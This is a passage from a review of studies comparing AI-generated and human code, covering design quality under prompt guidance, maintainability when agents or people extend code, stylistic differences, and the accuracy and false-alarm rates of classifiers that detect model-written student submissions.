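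The Kalah study shows that the models' designs departed from what the course teaches and what the prompt asked for, which is a fair reason to deduct marks in a course on design. It can't show whether the designs would have caused trouble later, because nobody in the study had to change one of the projects.

### What guidance in the prompt changed

Asking for better design did change the projects. Each cell gives the median with no, broad and specific guidance:

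| Model | Classes | Largest class's share of the code | Smells per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4 / 6 / 6 | 52% / 43% / 43% | 71 / 20 / 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 / 5 / 5 | 50% / 42% / 41% | 54 / 51 / 48 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 / 2 / 4 | 100% / 65% / 52% | 425 / 320 / 207 |

For GPT-5.4, the single broad sentence of guidance had nearly as much effect as the more detailed prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro needed the details, and without any guidance its typical project put the whole game into one class of 108 lines. More guidance also generally led the models to represent more concepts, but even with the most detailed prompt, GPT-5.4 did not create classes for houses and stores.

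Gemini 3.1 Pro is the exception to the finding about smells. Even with specific guidance, it had more smells per 1,000 lines than either group of students. Its median of 207 means about 33 smells in a project of 159 lines, compared with about five in GPT-5.4's 301 lines. Yet with the same guidance it passed the tests on the first attempt far more often than the other two models, and it scored better than the 2021 students on cohesion. The cohesion score is misleading because Gemini's classes had few fields, and its programs kept most of their data in temporary variables inside long, step-by-step methods. Without guidance, its median project scored a perfect 0. Someone choosing a model by test results or cohesion would have picked the one with the weakest object-oriented design.

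General advice may be too vague. In *From Cosmetic to Structural* (2026), an agent told to improve the maintainability of existing code mostly made safe, superficial edits, and renaming variables accounted for 41–57% of its changes. When a tool pointed it to particular code smells, it restructured more of the code but also risked breaking it more often. Zhang and colleagues recommend that people choose the classes and leave more of the rest to the model. They have not yet tested a prompt that lists the classes.

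Newer models may also divide code differently without being asked. When models rebuilt whole software projects in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026), a single agent wrote one file when running GPT-5.6 Sol and 21 when running GPT-6.1 Sol. More files did not always help. In one test on an interpreter for the programming language Lua, agents working in parallel lost some features because no agent was responsible for connecting two modules.

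### When someone has to change the code

People find out how maintainable a design is when they have to change it. Researchers have run experiments in which people change professional and open-source code, though apparently not student projects. The results also show whether the usual measures predict how hard a design is to change.

#### People changing the code

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 151 people, 95% of them professional developers. Some added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. Others then extended one of the resulting programs, assigned at random, without AI. The time they took and the quality of their code did not differ significantly according to whether the first developer had used AI. The experiment took place in late 2024, before coding agents were common, so the participants who had AI used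 it to help with the work and did not hand over the whole task.

#### Agents changing the code

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, deleted the contents of some functions in real projects and had an agent rewrite them. They kept only rewrites that passed the existing tests. The same model then attempted a further task twice, once starting from the agent's version and once from the developers' original. Across four models and four sets of tasks, the success rate was lower in 12 of the 16 combinations when the model started from the agent's version, by up to 13.1 percentage points.

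The researchers then looked at 405 cases in which only one of the two versions led to success. Differences in the inherited code's cyclomatic complexity, nesting, Halstead volume and length did not predict which version led to success, but differences in how the code handled errors or invalid input did. For example, an agent's function might return nothing where the developers' function reported an error. Where the agent had changed such behaviour, the odds that only the developers' version led to success were 1.83 times as high. All the factors together still explained only a small part of the outcomes.

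*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. Five coding systems, each with two models, made the later changes twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from their own earlier work. The share of tasks they solved was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own code.

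The main cause was that two thirds of these starting points already failed tests from an earlier change. The disadvantage disappeared when the agents' earlier code passed all those tests. In the remaining cases, six properties of the earlier changes, including the complexity of the new code and the number of other parts that depended on it, did not predict when an agent would fail on its own code but succeed on the developers'. There were only 36 such failures, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

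The two studies reached different conclusions about agent code that passes its tests, perhaps because their test suites differed. A suite can miss changes in error handling if it doesn't check for them. But both studies found that the size and complexity of the inherited code are poor predictors of whether the next change will succeed.

#### Repeated changes

The Kalah models put much of their code into one class, and agents that keep extending their own code similarly put much of its complexity into complex functions. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 36 problems whose requirements grew in three to eight stages. It measured erosion, the share of a program's complexity that is in functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 10, giving longer functions more weight. Erosion averaged 68% in the agents' code and 34% in 473 open-source Python projects, and it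 rose over time in 77% of the agents' runs and 53% of the human projects. The comparison is rough because the human projects did different things and had many authors.

When the prompt warned against bloated code, GPT-5.5's erosion fell from 49% to 21%, but the share of stages at which its program passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. The code started out better, but its quality still got worse from stage to stage at about the same rate.

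#### The cost of messy code

Messy code may still take more effort to work on. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) built six pairs of projects. The two projects in each pair behaved the same but differed in how often they broke SonarQube's rules. In one pair, the messy version had 28 times as many violations per 1,000 lines. In 660 runs, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 did equally well on clean and messy versions, but on the clean ones it used 7–8% fewer tokens and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited. Both researchers work for SonarSource, which makes SonarQube.

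File size may explain part of that cost. In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026) had agents review and fix 465 changes that other agents had proposed to open-source projects. CodeHealth is a commercial score from 1 to 10 that falls as smells accumulate, and one of the researchers works for the company that sells it. Each extra point was associated with agents using 3.5–6.1% fewer tokens. This association disappeared after the researchers adjusted for file size, much as length explained most of the link between complexity and defects in section 6. They suggest that agents use more tokens on files with low scores because those files are large. If so, splitting the files up would help more than tidying them.

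#### Code in real projects

Another approach is to see how soon developers change agent-written code after accepting it. Some studies find that it lasts longer than human code, and others find that developers change it sooner. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, analysed the same 854,139 lines from 215 projects in 88 ways. Code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than human code. For Devin, an agent that works on its own, the result depended on the method. Developers changed its code sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses, but only three of those results held up once the researchers accounted for lines in the same project often changing together.

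*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed changes by five commercial agents for 90 days and found larger differences between agents than between agents and people on several measures of quality and maintenance. Pooling results across agents can therefore hide as much variation as pooling results across the three Kalah models would.

It would be hard to judge design quality even from a clear result. In *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026), developers changed agent-written files less often than human-written ones. That could mean that the files were sound, but the researchers point out that it could also mean that few people used them, or that developers left them alone because they were hard to understand.

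## Comparing style and telling the two apart

Two programs can give the same answers with the same design and still look like the work of different people. What remains to compare is style: the names, comments, spacing, line length, choice of language features and order of steps, and how much the programs for one task vary within a group. Here are two ways to finish the same Java method, invented as an illustration. The first is typical of a beginner and the second of a model:

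```java
if (score >= 50) {
    if (score >= 80) {
        return "distinction";
    } else {
        return "pass";
    }
} else {
    return "fail";
}
```

```java
return score >= 80 ? "distinction" : score >= 50 ? "pass" : "fail";
```

Both versions return the same word for any given score and have a cyclomatic complexity of 3. The beginner's version has nine lines averaging 15 characters, and the model's has one line of 67. The beginner checks the pass mark first and nests one `if` inside another, while the model checks the higher mark first and uses `? :`, Java's ternary operator, which picks one of two values depending on a condition.

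### Counting habits one by one

The simplest method is to measure one habit in every program and compare the two groups' averages. The result depends on who the people are, so a model can look terse beside beginners and wordy beside contest programmers. *Detecting ChatGPT-Generated Code in a CS1 Course* (Hoq, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared ChatGPT with students on ten short Java exercises. The students' programs had an average length of 17, apparently in lines, and ChatGPT's had 10. *Whodunit* (Idialu, Mathews and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with people who had solved problems on CodeChef, a programming contest site, and found that GPT-4's lines were longer on average. One of its examples adds up the palindromes (numbers that read the same in both directions) in a given range. The human program does this in seven lines, with names such as `l` and `r`. ChatGPT's program has one function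 for the palindrome test, another for the sum, and blank lines between the parts.

Human and model code can also score similarly for readability but have different faults. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design*, compared five recent models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.6, with human Python code from before 2022 on 2,735 tasks. They scored readability with a formula they had fitted to expert ratings. The models' code scored higher than the human code on 57% of the tasks from open-source projects and 51% of those from LeetCode. Two of the researchers then read 1,000 pairs of programs. The less readable human programs tended to lack necessary comments or change style partway through, while the less readable model programs tended to be needlessly complex and have comments that repeated the code. The formula agreed with the experts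 on only about three quarters of the test snippets, so the researchers' reading is probably more informative than the scores.

Variety within a group needs to be measured separately. In the Copilot study in section 5, for example, students found many more distinct solutions to one task than Copilot did, and comparing average line length would not show this.

### What a classifier's score means

No single habit is enough to tell who wrote a program, since some students also choose long names or write one-line solutions. Software that detects copying by comparing submissions does not help much either. Idialu and colleagues cite a study in which no Copilot solution was more than 36% similar to a student's.

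Stylometry, which identifies authors by combining many habits, is older than language models. Gurioli, Gabbrielli and Zacchiroli (2024), in *Is This You, LLM?*, mention a study that picked the right author of a Python program out of 229 programmers 54% of the time, when guessing would succeed less than 1% of the time. To compare students with a model, researchers train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples which combinations of habits go with each group, and test it on programs it has not seen. If it labels most of them correctly, the two groups write differently. If it is right only half the time on equal numbers of each, it has found no usable difference, though another classifier might.

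Three scores describe its mistakes. Precision is the share of flagged programs that really came from a model. Recall is the share of the model's programs that the classifier flagged. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a classifier flags 90% of model-written programs and wrongly flags 5% of student-written ones. Here is what happens in a class of 300, depending on how many students hand in a model's program:

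| Model-written programs | Correctly flagged | Students wrongly flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 90% | 0.90 |
| 20 | 18 | 14 | 56% | 0.69 |
| 0 | 0 | 15 | 0% | – |

Every row uses the same classifier. Researchers usually test on equal numbers of human-written and model-written programs, which makes precision higher than it would be in a class where few students use a model.

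False alarms also add up over a term. If they occur at random, an honest student has a 40% chance of at least one in ten assignments, which is about 120 students in this class. If they depend on a student's style, the detector wrongly flags fewer students, but it flags the same ones repeatedly. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more of the model's code. *Whitespaces Don't Lie* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which an aggressive detector may mislabel genuine student work and a lenient one may miss heavy reliance on AI tools.

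### Classifier studies

Idialu and colleagues used 399 Python problems from CodeChef. For each, they took two correct human solutions from 2020, before AI assistants were available, and asked GPT-4 for two different solutions, for a total of 798 programs from each source. They removed all comments, because GPT-4 comments almost every line if the prompt asks for an explanation and otherwise writes none. They measured 140 features of each program, such as average line length, the frequency of each keyword and how deeply the code is nested.

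The classifier reached an F1 of 0.91. Average line length had the most influence, with longer lines making a program more likely to be classified as GPT-4's. Leaving out blank lines and the amount of white space, which are easy to change, lowered the score only to 0.89. Many of GPT-4's programs were wrong, so the researchers also tested the classifier on correct programs alone. It scored 0.86, against 0.87 on a mixed sample of the same size, so it was not just detecting incorrect code. With equal numbers of human and GPT-4 programs, a precision and recall of 0.91 mean that it wrongly flagged about 9% of the human programs. At that rate, it would flag about 27 students in a class of 300 who had all written their own code.

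Hoq and colleagues used a sample of human code better suited to a teacher's purposes, 3,162 correct student programs from a CS1 course in spring 2019. They collected 300 ChatGPT programs for each of the ten exercises. Four classifiers were right 90% to 95% of the time. The best one relied heavily on the difference illustrated above, since ChatGPT often used the ternary operator where students nested `if` statements.

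Their precision and recall figures use student-written programs as the positive class, so recall is the share of student programs that a classifier correctly identifies. One classifier had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.87. Nearly every program it labelled as a student's was one, but it attributed 13% of the student programs to ChatGPT. Another had a recall of 0.95, and so the same 5% false-alarm rate as the example.

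The scores are probably also too high because the same ten exercises supplied both the training and the test programs, and 300 answers to one short exercise are bound to include near copies. Hoq and colleagues acknowledge that the classifiers may have learned a few variations too closely. Idialu and colleagues avoided this by keeping all the programs for a problem together, so that the classifier was tested only on problems it had not seen.

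Hoq and colleagues admit that a classifier's label also gives a teacher nothing to show the student. In a fuller version of the study, *Detecting ChatGPT-Generated Code Submissions in a CS1 Course Using Machine Learning Models*, Hoq, Shi and colleagues (2024) looked for signs that an instructor could check by eye. People can sometimes tell the two apart without a list of signs, since the Durham markers in section 4 told human plots from AI plots 85% of the time.

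Gurioli and colleagues tried to cover ten programming languages with one classifier. Their human programs came from Rosetta Code, a site that collects solutions to the same tasks in many languages. They generated the rest by using StarCoder2, an open code model, to translate human solutions from one language into another. The full dataset has 121,247 snippets. Their classifier is a neural network that takes the code itself as input, without a list of features, and it was right 84.1% of the time on average.

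Classifiers for a single language did better, but their accuracy dropped by about 18 points when StarCoder2 had translated the test programs from a different language than the training programs. The classifiers had partly learned the traces of translation from one particular source language.

### Newer models, other prompts and edited code

The ten-language classifier was not trained on ChatGPT's code. It was right 72.8% of the time on another team's collection of ChatGPT programs in Python, while a classifier that team had trained on the collection reached about 98%. *AICD Bench* (2026) argues that most high scores across the field come from tests with the same models, languages and kinds of task as the training data.

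In *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life*, Djire (2026) tested three existing detectors on 18 problems, each with one human solution and one from each of seven AI tools. Two detectors labelled almost everything as AI. For every tool, they had an accuracy of 0.50, because half of the 36 programs were written by AI, and an F1 of 0.00, because Djire treats human code as the positive class and they identified no human program correctly. With AI as the positive class, the same labels would give an F1 of 0.67, so an F1 is hard to interpret unless the positive class is stated.

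Djire concludes that detectors stop working as models change. That may be true, but this test is weak evidence for it. The seven tools date from about the same time as the two detectors, and one is ChatGPT, whose code one of the detectors was built to recognise. Narrow training or a poor fit with these short programs seems a more likely cause of the detectors' poor results than age.

Asking a general language model who wrote a program sometimes worked better. GPT-5-mini reached an F1 of 0.75 to 0.95 with a plain question, but only 0.25 to 0.40 when the prompt told it to consider the wording and purpose of the code first. The same instructions raised the F1 of Meta's open model Llama from 0 to between 0.62 and 0.74. The exact figures could easily change because there were only 18 problems, but a teacher could not have known in advance which prompt would work better.

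Prompts also change the code that a classifier has to judge. In *Show and Tell*, Bohr (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write the same data-checking tool in 160 sessions with four kinds of prompt. Nearly all the programs worked. They were shorter than those from the plain prompt when the prompt asked for minimal code or showed short examples, and shortest when it did both. After a follow-up request for improvements, the programs from sessions with examples alone grew much longer, while those from sessions with instructions stayed more compact. How much a model comments or checks its input therefore depends partly on the prompt. Prompting had less effect in a quick trial by Hoq and colleagues in 2023, in which ChatGPT kept using ternary operators even after they asked it to write as a novice.

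In the earlier work that Racovan and colleagues summarise, even minor edits to a model's code sharply reduced the share that detectors caught, and the detectors that caught the most also raised many false alarms. One detector reached an F1 score of 0.98 to 0.99, but only for a course with unchanged assignments and for the models it had been trained on. In another study, simpler checks for unusual style caught only 44% of ChatGPT's programs.

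If a student writes a draft and a model tidies it, neither "student" nor "model" is a correct label, and an accuracy figure from tests on code written entirely by one or the other does not apply. In *code_transformed*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025) had six models solve contest problems, once from the description alone and once with a correct human solution to revise. They measured similarity on a scale where 1 means that two programs use the same words in the same proportions. In Python, the revisions were closer to the human solutions, with a similarity of 0.50 to 0.85, than the solutions the models wrote from the description alone, which had 0.21 to 0.27.

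### Training a model to write like a student

*ParaStudent* tests how closely a language model can imitate the code of a class of students. It starts from four features of student code: functional errors, an unpolished and wordy style, unusual structure, and revision in small steps. The researchers used submissions to CS 61A, an introductory course at the University of California, Berkeley, from spring 2021 to fall 2022. They left out later semesters because students might have used ChatGPT. The data include every attempt, for a total of 689,023 submissions from 5,478 students on 33 problems.

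They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 Coder 7B, a small open model, on 244,483 of the submissions. They compared it with the original model and with GPT-4.1, both of which worked from a prompt alone. In one experiment, each model wrote a student's first, middle or last submission. In the other, each model was given a student's previous one or three attempts and wrote the next one.

The table shows the results of the second experiment. In each cell, the first figure is for problems that were in the training data and the second is for new problems. None of the students were in the training data. PEP 8 is Python's official style guide. The style score combines a program's length with the size and shape of its syntax tree, so a higher score means longer, more sprawling code.

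| Author of the next submission | Passed all tests | PEP 8 violations | Style score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 9.8% / 12.1% | 6.9 / 9.4 | 0.64 / 1.66 |
| Qwen, trained on student code | 10.5% / 6.3% | 7.0 / 9.4 | 0.70 / 1.69 |
| Qwen, prompted | 24.6% / 41.6% | 5.8 / 8.3 | −0.03 / 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 96.7% / 100.0% | 7.0 / 8.6 | −0.04 / 0.08 |

Students rarely pass here because most of their attempts are drafts. GPT-4.1 solved the problem almost every time, whatever stage the student had reached, and changed large parts of the program to do so. The trained model made small changes, as students do. GPT-4.1 still matched the students' average number of PEP 8 violations on the familiar problems, so one matching average is weak evidence that a model writes code as students do.

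The trained model always saw the student's real previous attempts, which helped it considerably. A program that simply copied the student's last attempt would also come close to the students on most of these measures, but the comparison does not include such a baseline.

The first experiment is harder because the models do not see the student's earlier drafts of the problem. On familiar problems, the trained model again came closest to the students. On new problems, it often failed to reach a correct final program, and its style was further from the students' than GPT-4.1's was. When the models saw no other work by the student, the trained model's final programs had an average style score of −0.13, compared with 0.30 for GPT-4.1's and 0.78 for the students'. The trained model had apparently learned more about how students tackle particular exercises than about how they write in general.

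None of the models varied as much in style as the class did. In final programs on new problems, the standard deviation of PEP 8 violations was 5.4 for the students and about 1.1 for GPT-4.1. For the trained model it was 2.2, or 3.3 when the model also saw the student's work on an earlier problem. The study covers one Python course, so another course might give different results.

### When a difference in style is a fault

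A style checker or an experienced reviewer might prefer the one-line method at the start of this section, although many would object to its nested ternary operator. The method doesn't suit the week on `if` statements in a first-year course, because the exercise is meant to have students practise nesting conditions and the one-line version skips that practice.

Generated code often uses features that students haven't been taught. Vahid (2023), in *Emails for SIGCSE list about CS and poor use of ChatGPT*, had students try ChatGPT on dozens of CS1 programs. ChatGPT averaged 96% on the autograder for one class, but it often used constructs that neither the class nor the book had taught, such as loops that run until a `break` command stops them. In Tartu, the chatbots lost no marks for using a sorting technique that hadn't been taught.

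There is a good case for taking off marks when students use features the course hasn't taught. Classmates and teaching assistants have to read the code, and the first-year students who tried to predict what Code Llama's programs would do had trouble with unfamiliar Python. A student who cannot explain a feature also cannot fix code that uses it. But some students learned to program before the course, and a rule against anything untaught would punish them for it. Naming the required technique in the assignment avoids most of this problem.

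The right amount of commenting also depends on the reader. A comment that repeats what the next line does is clutter to a professional, and Ye and colleagues count it as a fault, but some courses ask beginners to write such comments. A study that scores comments should therefore use the course's own rules. Without them, a difference in how often people and models write comments doesn't show whose commenting is better.

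### Human code is moving toward models' habits

All of these comparisons assume that human style doesn't change. Xu and colleagues checked this with 22,074 GitHub projects linked to research papers from 2020 to 2025. Models tend to write longer names than people do and to join words with underscores, as in `max_length` (snake case). The share of Python function names in snake case rose from 40.7% in early 2023 to 49.8% in the third quarter of 2025, and names became longer. Fewer habits changed clearly in C and C++, and some of the trends began before ChatGPT was released.

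*Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality* (Tamura and Tsugawa, 2026) covers six languages and a much wider range of GitHub projects. Among projects created in September 2025, those whose change history mentioned an AI tool had longer names in every language. Python function names averaged 16.0 characters in these projects and 13.7 in the others. The projects that mentioned AI also followed each language's usual convention more often, with more snake case in Python and more names like `maxLength` in Java. Models may therefore be strengthening existing conventions more than spreading one of their own.

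The researchers also described each project's naming style with 27 measures and calculated the average distance between projects. In Python, this distance fell by 19.7% between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. Naming in the other languages also became more uniform, though at different times. But in five of the six languages, projects whose owners had worked together still had more similar names than projects whose owners had not.

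Neither study proves that AI caused the change. Projects that mention an AI tool may differ from others in many ways, and Tamura and Tsugawa analyzed the code as it stood when they downloaded it, so some older projects include later edits. The projects are also not student programs. Similar signs appear in classroom work, though. *Changes in Coding Behavior and Performance Since the Introduction of LLMs* reports emojis, formatting marks and extra documentation in recent submissions.

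If the trend continues, older classifiers will become less accurate and less fair to students. The human programs in the two studies of ChatGPT and GPT-4 date from 2019 and 2020. A student in 2026 may write long names in snake case because an editor suggested them or because example code online now looks like that. A classifier trained on the older programs would be more likely to mistake that student's work for a model's.
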